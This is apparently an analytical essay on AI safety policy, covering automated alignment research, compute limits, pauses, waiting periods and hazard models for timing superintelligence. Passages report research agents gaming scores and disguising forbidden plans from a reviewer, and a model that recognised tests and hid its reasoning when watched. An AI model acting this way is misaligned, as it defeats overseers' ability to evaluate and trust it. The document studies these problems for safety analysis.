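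There is little evidence on how large this loss is. The methods from the August experiment still worked on larger models, but the largest had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Chen and colleagues also ran the agents directly on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, and the agents again reduced all ten failures. This shows that the search works at those sizes, but it is weaker evidence on whether a method found on a small model will work on a large one. But according to Winsome Marketing, Anthropic acknowledged that the April result had not transferred cleanly to production-scale models.

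Another test was closer to the real problem of using existing models to align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's training, closed 72 percent.

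This is impressive, but some of the improvement may be specific to Petri, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit and the final score also came from it. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. A model far stronger than its supervisor could behave well in an audit because it recognises that it is being audited. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more aware of being evaluated, but that awareness may become harder to detect as models improve.

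Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date or loses value on stronger models. If this is wrong, the fall from 75 to 58 percent is too optimistic, and the case for doing some of the research late, on models that resemble the dangerous ones, is stronger. Such late research is hard to do if nobody slows down at that point.

### Safety work that advances capability

The AI Futures Project guesses that published safety research advances capability a fifth as much as capability research with the same compute. Under Gan's assumptions about research speed, this spillover would bring the deadline forward only slightly. If a company raised safety research's share of its compute from 5 to 15 percent by taking compute from customers, the extra safety work would advance capability as much as raising capability research's share from 50 to 52 percent. The 18-month takeoff period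 would then end about a week earlier, while safety learning would go 37 percent faster.

The spillover could be much larger for some kinds of work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better research assistant. Automated safety research may have a spillover too. Chen and colleagues' agents propose, train and test ways to improve whatever score someone gives them, so they could also raise a score for coding ability, and their code is public. Publishing it may not matter much, because AI companies can build such systems themselves, but the example shows how hard it is to speed up only one kind of research.

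Spillover is also hard to measure when the two kinds of work overlap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) has a whole supplement on how to separate capability research from other research. A rule requiring companies to spend a minimum share on safety would give them a reason to count doubtful cases as safety work, the opposite of what Anthropic did in its July count.

For a regulator, knowing whether safety research spills over into capability may be more useful than knowing how productive it is. Gan considers a regulator who must divide compute in advance, under 13 sets of assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten sets without spillover, not knowing which is right adds at most 0.15 percentage points of catastrophe risk at the main budget. When spillover is possible, it adds up to 5.9 points in the main case. Safety work that advances capability causes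 less delay, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could assign more compute to safety.

### Could AI compress years of safety research into months?

Optimists can point out that the agents overtook experienced researchers within about a working day, at a small fraction of the cost. Wen and colleagues think automating this kind of research is already practical. The time saved would depend mainly on how much of the work is of this kind. Suppose a safety programme would take people five years, and AI can do 90 percent of it 20 times as fast. If people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole programme takes about nine months. If AI can do only half of it, the programme takes more than two and a half years, however fast the AI is.

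People therefore have a strong reason to turn more of alignment into problems that can be scored. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would take a few examples of a newly discovered failure and build a realistic test for it. If this worked, agents could work on failures that have no benchmark. But someone would still have to notice the failure and judge whether the test captured it.

The pessimistic view is that automation relies on the systems whose safety is in doubt. Of the 1,601 attempts in the August experiment, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by luck, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded the attempts they caught, and none had produced a winning method. But the monitor that looked for cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents.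 Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

Large-scale safety research would need teams of agents, which may have problems that single agents do not. In another study, Anthropic found that AI organisations (teams of agents with a common goal) produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. An agent could also do subtly bad safety research to pass a hidden flaw on to its successor, and this would be much harder to notice than a suspicious benchmark score. For this reason, Chen and colleagues consider it comparatively safe to automate work that an objective test can check, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that unnoticed errors in other work could be dangerous. If companies follow that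 advice, people will still do the hardest work, and the time saved will be closer to the case where AI can do only half of the research.

Even trustworthy automation may not help if it speeds up everything. In the 60-month example, doubling the speed of both safety and capability research would still leave only 60 units at the deadline. Researchers gain only if safety speeds up more than capability does. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Nobody has produced a comparable figure for safety. The danger would be greatest if AI systems built their successors without humans. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said that whether alignment could be solved in that case was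 among the things it was least certain about, because rare failures might become more common and less well understood with each generation.

### Nobody has measured the effect on risk

Safety productivity is how much protection a month of research yields, and none of these experiments measures it. Closing 82 percent of the gap on deception tests does not make a catastrophe 82 percent less likely. If the main danger came from a failure that no benchmark covers, the agents could get perfect scores on the tests for all ten failures and barely reduce the risk. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to measure or forecast the trend even in automated AI research as a whole.

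Gan estimates the productivity of safety research by working backwards from a forecast. The AI Futures Project judged that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to have this effect. This calculation gives the earlier figure of 36 percent of the hazard remaining after a year of ordinary safety research. If safety research were half as productive, about 60 percent would remain.

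To replace this guess with a measurement, researchers would have to estimate the risk before and after a given piece of safety work, and agree on both estimates. In Gan's calculations, the uncertainty has little effect on how a regulator should divide compute, but it greatly affects whether that division is enough. The best fixed division leaves a catastrophe risk of about 58 percent under the main assumptions. The risk is 98 percent if safety research is weak, transfers poorly to stronger models and also advances capability.

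## How many months do pauses, compute limits and waiting periods gain?

The number of months a given policy would gain is also uncertain, but researchers can at least estimate it from the inputs to AI development.

Delaying one input to AI development usually delays dangerous AI by much less. If the bricks for a house arrive six weeks late, the builders can lay the drains in the meantime and may finish only a few days behind schedule. An AI company needs chips, people, experiments, AI research assistants and long training runs. When a rule restricts one of these, the company can keep working with the others and may make up some of the lost time once the rule ends.

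### The research clock

Gan converts a restriction into months using a method called the research clock. Gan's papers are single-author working papers, and an AI model helped derive the algebra and write the simulation code. The papers' inputs are either assumptions or judgements borrowed from the AI Futures Project, so the results show only what would follow if those inputs were right.

The clock measures a company's progress through the takeoff period by how much research capacity it has used, instead of by the calendar. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so growing compute doubles research capacity every 12 months. In suitable units, a company at full speed has used

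2^(t/12) − 1

after t months. At the end of the 18-month takeoff period, this comes to 2^1.5 − 1, or about 1.83. Better models also make research faster, but the clock already allows for that, because it asks only how much capacity the full-speed company had used when it reached each level of capability. Any other company completes the takeoff period when it too has used 1.83 units.

A company that halves its research compute works at 1/√2 of full speed, or about 71 percent. It finishes when

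0.71 × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83,

which gives 2^(t/12) = 3.59 and t = 22.1 months. This is the four-month delay mentioned earlier. If compute did not grow, the company would finish 7.5 months late.

Gan's scenario assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is fast. Gan chose the figure as an illustration, and notes that Anthropic's compute spending grew at about that rate between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that such growth will be hard to sustain, because each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time from starting a project to deploying the result. Investors would also want to see returns before paying for the next increase. If growth slows, a given cut in research compute will gain more months than it does in Gan's scenario.

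### Limits on compute for AI research

A government could cap the compute that companies use for capability research, or set minimum shares for other uses. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The project's projections add another 5 percent for spillover from the safety research, making the effective share 10 percent.

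Gan's clock gives a rough idea of what such limits would achieve. The table assumes that the limits apply throughout a takeoff period that would otherwise last 18 months. The rows for 50 and 25 percent give Gan's results, and the others apply the same formula.

| Effective share of compute for capability research | Completion if compute doubles every six months | Completion if compute stays constant |
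|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | Month 18 | Month 18 |
| 25% | Month 22.1 | Month 25.5 |
| 10% | Month 28.2 | Month 40.2 |
| 5% | Month 33.1 | Month 56.9 |

With growing compute, the project's minimum shares would gain about ten months. They would gain five months more if safety research had no effect on capability. Giving capability research another 5 percent of all compute would reduce the gain by only about 16 days if it already had half, but by much more if it had almost none.

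For the same reason, mild limits gain very little time. Cutting the research share from 50 to 49 percent gains about three days, while cutting it from 10 to 9 percent gains about three weeks. Cheating also matters more under strict limits. If a company with an effective share of 10 percent secretly used another 5 percent for capability research, it would finish nearly three months earlier.

The AI Futures Project describes some ways a company could do this without obviously breaking the rule. It could have an outside customer use its models to generate training data, count the work as customer service, and then buy the data. It could also train on records of how customers used its models. The project would therefore ban companies from training on customer data or buying AI-generated data from outside, and would give auditors about as much access as a trusted employee.

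The square-root rule may underestimate how much a cut in compute slows takeoff. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. It estimates that takeoff would be about 6 times slower at a company that lost nine tenths of its research and training compute, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate compares companies with and without the cut, and holds each one's compute constant afterwards. The square-root rule predicts that the same cut would slow takeoff only 3.2 times, which is below the interval.

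The estimates differ because the cut affects training as well as the search for better methods. A company with a tenth of the compute makes discoveries more slowly and also has a tenth as much computation to apply each discovery to. It therefore needs better software to reach the same capability, and improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Suppose the cut makes software research k times slower at any given level of software, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. The model's equations then give an overall slowdown of

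N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β)).

The slowdown equals k if improvements never get harder to find (β = 0), and approaches the full factor of 10 if they get harder extremely quickly. With illustrative values of k = 3.2 and β = 1, the slowdown is about 5.7.

The estimate of 6 may be somewhat low, because the model assumes that a company can always improve what it has already trained instead of starting from scratch. But the estimate also depends on how strongly software progress responds to compute for experiments, a figure taken from a poll of AI researchers. In the discussion under the post, the estimate dropped to about 5 for a cut made two years before AI fully automates coding.

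A factor of 6 gains fewer months if less of the takeoff period is left. One commenter modelled an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the leading company's compute and damaged the chip supply chain. In the model, the attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years if it came early, but by only six months if it came shortly before training would have finished.

### Slower growth in compute

Policy could also slow the growth of compute instead of reducing the amount, for example by limiting chip production. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a person. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially.

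In their model, compute helps in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. If both uses grow together, then in the long run

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute,

where c is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Five doublings at the old rate took 35 months, and would now take 70. Unlike a single cut, slower growth causes a delay that keeps getting longer.

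They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. Slower growth in spending causes the delay here, but a limit on chip production should have a similar effect if it slowed compute growth by as much.

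The evidence for a constant c is reasonable but limited. The researchers compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, that were trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation in time horizon left after accounting for model family and benchmark. This rose to 95 percent after correcting for the larger models having too little training data for their size. The gains seemed to level off slightly at the top of the range, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

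More importantly, the model has no term for research labour, so it cannot represent a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve one another without more chips. If that can happen, limiting compute growth could gain far less time than projected.

### Why a 12-month pause may gain only five months

A full pause looks easier to calculate, but its gain depends on what happens to compute in the meantime. Suppose capability research stops for the first 12 months of the takeoff period, companies keep adding chips, and research then resumes at full speed. By month 12, the companies have four times as much compute as at the start, so the same research goes twice as fast. On Gan's clock, the capacity of the first 12 months is lost, and the takeoff period ends when

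2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83.

This gives t = 23.2 months. The 12-month pause gains only 5.2 months, because the research that would have taken 18 months from the start takes 11.2 months after the pause. By the same calculation, a six-month pause gains 2.4 months and a two-year pause gains 12.5.

This acceleration comes from an overhang, the unused chips and ideas that pile up during a pause. Gan's calculations for a 12-month pause leave out this effect by assuming that compute also stops growing, so the pause gains the full 12 months. The earlier estimate of safety productivity depends on that assumption.

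The gain also shrinks as capability rises. The first advance after the pause comes 12 months late, but companies reach the middle of the capability scale only about six months late. They then get through the second half in about two months instead of three. A pause can therefore shorten the most dangerous part of the takeoff period, even though it delays the start of that part. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* similarly warns that pausing and restarting before a critical period may add no time to that period, or may even shorten it.

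The clock is not much use for very long pauses. If compute doubles every six months during a ten-year pause, it implies that companies would complete the whole takeoff period in about a day once the pause ended. Trammell's point that some research has to happen in sequence makes this very hard to believe. The chip supply could also hardly grow a millionfold if companies could not use the chips to train anything new.

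### What would reduce the rebound?

The most direct remedy is to slow the growth of compute during the pause. If compute doubled once in the 12 months instead of twice, and then grew at its usual rate, the takeoff period would end at month 26.4. The pause would gain 8.4 months instead of 5.2.

A pause might slow compute growth even without other rules, because companies would need fewer chips for training. After Amodei's September essay, the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares fell by 3 percent and Intel's by 6. But companies could still serve customers with existing models, and an analyst at SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that he expected no material slowdown in growth. Gan also cites an AI company's statement that it commits to most of its compute years in advance. A one-year pause would probably end before companies had changed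 their plans much.

Governments could also lift the restriction gradually. If companies could at first use only as much research compute as they had before the pause, and the limit then doubled every six months, they would lose the benefit of the chips they had accumulated, and the pause would gain the full 12 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on total research compute, a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs in case of evasion. Governments could raise the cap over time and adjust the rate as they learn more, so nobody would need to know in advance when the critical period will begin.

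Ideas are harder to control than chips. The AI Futures Project expects that during a full pause, companies might generate training data for later use, and human researchers would still find cheaper ways to run existing models. A compute shortage could also lead researchers to look harder for efficient methods. If those methods work at larger scales, they will be even more useful once more compute is available.

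People disagree about whether overhangs happen at all. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later if and only if two conditions are met. The limit must end suddenly or be evaded, and progress must be able to largely catch up with where it would have been. The 12-month example assumes that the limit ends suddenly, and most of the catching up follows from the example's assumptions about compute.

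AI Impacts also looked for examples of overhangs in other technologies and found none. But a commenter suggested a good reason why AI might be different. Progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, so little potential for rapid catch-up builds up if that research stops. If AI progress depends mainly on compute, a pause could still create an overhang, because compute will keep getting cheaper during the pause. The lack of earlier examples is therefore fairly weak evidence about a pause that doesn't restrict chip production.

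### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" that would largely avoid this problem. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run a finished model but can't practically train a new one. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, described the plan in Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

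The new chips would restrict operations that are needed to train a model but not to run it. One version would build the structure and learned parameters of a single approved model into the chip. Chips like this already exist, but they are not very attractive while companies replace their models every few months. A pause would make them more attractive because the approved model would stay current for longer.

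Under the proposal, inspectors would first have to find and register nearly all existing training chips and verify that nobody was using them for training. Those chips would then go out of service as inference-only chips replaced them. Fithian admits that the verification tools are still in development, but argues that they only need to catch very large violations. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's frontier model, took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

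The authors think the pause could be sustained for about ten years. This is much longer than any other delay discussed here, but it is their judgment and does not come from a model like Gan's clock. It also assumes that the American and Chinese governments both want a pause and can check on each other. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an op-ed in Mint by Fithian, Holliday and an economist at Berkeley, says the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

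That condition could make a large difference. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that algorithmic progress makes training compute go about 3.5 times further each year. If this continued for five years, about 190 chips could do the work of 100,000, which would make it far harder to catch someone training another Astra. If efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the job would still take about 1,700 chips after ten years.

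The slower rate is more plausible if researchers lose most of the chips they use for experiments. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress gradually slows towards zero when compute for experiments stops growing. The existing training chips have to go out of service because researchers could otherwise use them to look for methods that would eventually defeat the pause. Under the op-ed's proposal, people could still use training chips for declared research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". These would make the pause less harmful to science, but inspectors would have to watch for efficiency gains there too.

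Once the old chips were gone, companies would have large numbers of inference chips but could not resume training at full speed until factories produced new training chips. The hardware overhang should therefore be much smaller than after an ordinary pause.

### Waiting periods before new models do AI research

Governments could also limit which models do the research. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. People could test the new model in the meantime. The company could continue its research with older models, but it would work more slowly than with the new one.

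Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. A 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day period as an experiment. If it kept to that period throughout takeoff, the delays would be about 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively.

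The delay to the later milestone is roughly twice the waiting period, because the wait affects more than one generation of models. In an invented example, a company builds five generations in a row and waits two months before using each new model for research. It would lose ten months if research stopped during each wait, or five if older models did half as much as the new one would have done. The loss is smaller early in takeoff, when a new model is less of an improvement over people and older models.

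Lifland calls one of the assumptions behind the longer waiting period generous. The waiting period starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company might avoid a rule like Amodei's by making many small improvements, each below the threshold. If regulators could not prevent that, the rule would gain fewer months than estimated.

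The estimates are also medians from wide distributions, and the model behind them has changed a good deal. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts the full automation of coding, one of the model's milestones, three to five years later than the previous version did. Estimates of delay should be more stable than the dates, since the forecasts with and without a policy share most of their assumptions. Even so, the difference between gaining two weeks and gaining three is probably too small to take seriously.

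In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested a stricter version, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Compared with the project's minimum compute shares, this rule would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. It would also have a larger effect if takeoff were fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be much further behind the newest models. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect.

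A waiting period requires auditors to decide whether a model is doing AI research, while a compute limit requires them to check how a company uses its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research with some practice. The project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but might drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

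The companies' own pauses in 2026 were short, and each stopped only part of a company's work. OpenAI paused training of new models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and promised to strengthen its cyber defences. It had resumed training by mid-September, according to the L.A. Times. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company stopped trial-and-error training intended for deployed models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

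This probably delayed OpenAI by less than two weeks, though it is hard to say by how much. On Gan's clock, stopping all capability research for two weeks at the start of the takeoff period, while chips continued to accumulate, would delay completion by about five days. OpenAI did not stop all capability research, and its rivals did not have to stop any.

The pause also gave OpenAI time to tighten its security and run more safety tests. But 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in about half of the tests, the model, Astra, could tell that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

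Anthropic postponed a pretraining run by six weeks but continued the rest of its research. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. On Gan's clock, stopping all capability research for six weeks at the start of takeoff would gain about 15 days. The two estimates use different models, but much of the gap probably comes from the research Anthropic continued, because it could test better methods and improve its existing models, then use what it learned when pretraining began.

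Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is a slight underestimate, and the way the project's model treats training may be one reason. The model's standard version multiplies all the computation a company has ever used for training by the quality of its current software, so a better algorithm found during the six weeks counts as if the company had used it in all its earlier training. But the company has to do new training to benefit from the algorithm, and the postponement delays some of that training.

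## When does waiting lower the risk, and when does it raise it?

A pause or a compute limit helps only if people learn enough in the extra months to outweigh the danger of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a minimal model of this trade-off by Damon Binder (2021). In the model, humanity can launch a superintelligence whenever it chooses. The launch may go wrong, but safety research makes this less likely over time. Until the launch, humanity faces a background risk from wars, engineered diseases and other catastrophes. A safe superintelligence would remove that risk.

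Suppose the launch would go wrong with probability q, safety research reduces q by a fraction r each year, and the background risk is b a year. Another year of waiting lowers the launch risk by about r × q. It also brings a chance b that some other catastrophe comes first. That is a loss only if the launch would have gone well, which has probability 1 − q. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as

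r × q > b × (1 − q),

and the best time to launch is when the two sides are equal, at q = b/(b + r).

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while the background risk is 0.2 percent a year. The first year of waiting lowers the launch risk by 2 percentage points and adds less than 0.2 points of background risk. Humanity should wait about 22 years, until the launch risk is just under 2 percent. If the background risk were 2 percent a year, it should wait only about two years and accept a launch risk of 16 percent.

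In the model, waiting forever is never the best choice while some background risk remains, because that risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. If safety research achieved nothing, the best choice would be to launch at once, however dangerous that was. This strange result depends on the assumption that people can reduce the background risk only by building superintelligence.

### Gan's hazard equation

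Binder's model has a single dangerous launch, but AI companies release a series of increasingly capable models, and any of them could cause a catastrophe. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed) × e^(−S).

State risk comes from using the current model and is measured per month. Step risk comes from building a stronger model and is measured per unit of capability gained, where capability runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. Multiplying step risk by the speed of progress, in units of capability per month, converts it to a monthly risk. During a pause the speed is zero, so only state risk remains.

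S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the hazard that remains after people have applied it. Each 0.69 added to S halves the hazard. In Gan's scenario, ordinary safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month, so it takes about eight months to halve the hazard of every later model.

At full speed, the hazard rises from 0.0047 a month at the start of the takeoff period to 1.20 a month at the end. The hazard is a rate, not a probability, so it can exceed 1, and a whole month at 1.20 would bring a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final hazard would be 5.6 a month. Gan assumes that state risk and step risk contribute equally throughout, an assumption nobody has tested.

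Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H).

At full speed H is 1.386, which gives the 75 percent that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

The equation leads to a waiting condition much like Binder's. Let m be the safety knowledge that a month of waiting adds, A the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. A month of waiting removes a fraction of about m from all the later hazard, but adds w. It lowers the total if

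m × A > w.

This assumes that the company resumes its original path after the wait. At the start of Gan's takeoff period, m × A is 0.119 and w is 0.00235, so the first month of waiting removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds. Waiting would stop being worthwhile only if the current model's hazard reached about 12 percent a month.

### What a 12-month pause does in the scenario

Suppose companies stop capability research for the first 12 months of the takeoff period but continue safety research at the usual rate. Compute also stops growing, so the pause causes no overhang. After 12 months, S has grown by 1.03, which reduces the later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard after the pause is therefore 0.493 instead of 1.386.

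The hazard from the model in use starts at 0.00235 a month and falls as safety knowledge grows, so the 12-month wait adds only 0.018. The total hazard is then 0.511, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 40 percent.

Gan fitted the productivity of safety research to produce the 40 percent, so the calculation illustrates how a 12-month pause can reduce risk but is not evidence of how large the reduction would be. The table shows how much the result depends on the fitted value. The row for the fitted productivity gives Gan's result, and the rows below it apply the same formula to other values, keeping the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent.

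| Productivity of safety research | Hazard added during the pause | Hazard after the pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | 1.386 | 75% |
| As fitted by Gan | 0.018 | 0.493 | 40% |
| Half as productive | 0.022 | 0.827 | 57% |
| A tenth as productive | 0.027 | 1.250 | 72% |
| No learning at all | 0.028 | 1.386 | 76% |

An early pause would reduce the risk even if safety research had only about a fiftieth of its fitted productivity, though the size of the reduction is much more sensitive to that productivity. This result depends on the scenario's assumption that the first model of the takeoff period is nearly harmless. If systems at that stage could already do a great deal of damage, waiting would add much more risk.

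Many people also think 75 percent is too high an estimate of the chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan cites a group of forecasters who gave a 25 percent chance of misaligned AI taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan also considers a variant where full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. He assumes that the safety regime cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion as before, which leaves a 10 percent chance. The pause then removes 15 percentage points of risk instead of 35, even though safety research is just as productive.

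### Why slowing down can add danger

If safety research produces no useful knowledge, m × A is zero and the waiting condition cannot hold. In the table, pausing then raises the chance of catastrophe by less than a percentage point, because the pause comes when the model in use is fairly safe. Slowing development throughout the takeoff period is worse, because it also prolongs the use of the dangerous models.

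Suppose AI has to pass through ten stages. Using the models at each stage carries a state risk of 0.01 a month, and each advance adds a step risk of 0.02. At one stage a month, the state risk adds up to 0.10 and the step risk to 0.20, for a total hazard of 0.30. At half the speed, the state risk doubles to 0.20 but the step risk stays the same, because there are still ten advances. The total hazard rises to 0.40, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 26 to 33 percent.

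Gan credits Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) with this distinction between the risk of time and the risk of progress. If standing still is dangerous, faster progress can lower the total risk by getting people through the danger sooner. Bostrom summarises a related argument that Aschenbrenner made earlier about economic growth. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could then improve the chance of long-run survival even if it raised the risk in the near term.

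For AI, the size of this effect depends on which part of the takeoff period a policy prolongs. Gan calculates that if safety research achieved nothing, delaying the end of the takeoff period by 12 months through minimum compute shares for safety and customers would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A rule that let only older models do AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because it would slow progress most near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous.

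These results assume that an advance is equally risky at any speed. This seems doubtful, since a company in a hurry has less time to test a new model or notice that something is wrong. Suppose that, in the ten-stage example, halving the speed of an advance also halved its risk. At half speed, the step risk would fall to 0.10, which would offset the extra state risk and leave the total at 0.30. If haste were any more dangerous than that, slowing down would reduce the total risk even without any safety research.

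A pause can also help without any learning if compute keeps growing, because companies then get through the later, more dangerous stages faster. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage removes 0.201, so the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. People usually worry about this rebound, which they call an overhang. It would be unwise to rely on it, because it reduces the risk here only under Gan's assumption that rapid advances are no more dangerous than slow ones.

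Delay can also raise the risk even when safety research is making progress. Gan considers a case in which all models are equally dangerous to use, there is no step risk, safety research gradually reduces the danger, and the danger ends with the takeoff period. A company that takes 24 months faces the same hazard during the first 18 months as a company that finishes in 18, and then faces six more months of hazard. In the main scenario, delay is worthwhile because later models are much more dangerous than earlier ones, and delay allows more safety research to be done before the danger is greatest. Delay would help even more if the danger continued after the takeoff period, because the extra knowledge would continue to reduce it.

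### What if only people now alive count?

Gan and Binder count only catastrophes, but people also die of ordinary causes during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a "person-affecting" stance, which means he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He doesn't address how best to minimise existential risk.

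He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching would then increase expected lifespan if

(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk of universal death below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

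The more useful question is how long to wait if safety research is reducing the risk. Bostrom assumes that people die at a rate of 1/40 a year before a successful launch and 1/1,400 afterwards. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

q = (1/40 − 1/1,400)/(1/40 + r).

This condition is almost the same as Binder's, but it uses a person's chance of dying in a given year instead of humanity's. If safety research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 percent.

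Bostrom then adds a 3 percent annual discount, which gives less weight to years further in the future. Next, he also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and finally that people would be reluctant to gamble the years they have for a chance of many more. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for an initial risk of 50 percent.

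| Fall in risk per year | Basic model | With discounting | Life also twice as good | Also averse to gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

In the basic model, the best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting lowers it from 50 to 49.5 percent, while about 2.5 percent of people die. If it falls by 90 percent a year, it is down to about 1 percent after 1.7 years, and waiting longer gains little. The best wait is longest at rates in between, when research is fast enough to help but still takes years.

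The results hardly change from column to column when safety research is fast, but they vary widely when it is slow. With slow progress, a modest discount changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years, and assuming a better life after launch changes it back. So if safety research is slow, even someone who accepts the model's ethical assumptions can't get a clear answer from it.

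People could also test the system while they wait. The best plan is then to launch if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, instead of setting a fixed date. Testing is useful only if decision-makers are prepared to act on the results. Bostrom tried this approach in eight scenarios. In one, testing doubled the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and reduced the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raised the risk.

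The best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and seriously ill people may not survive a long delay, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose, so both groups should usually prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people would. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore wait less.

### How many deaths would a delay cause?

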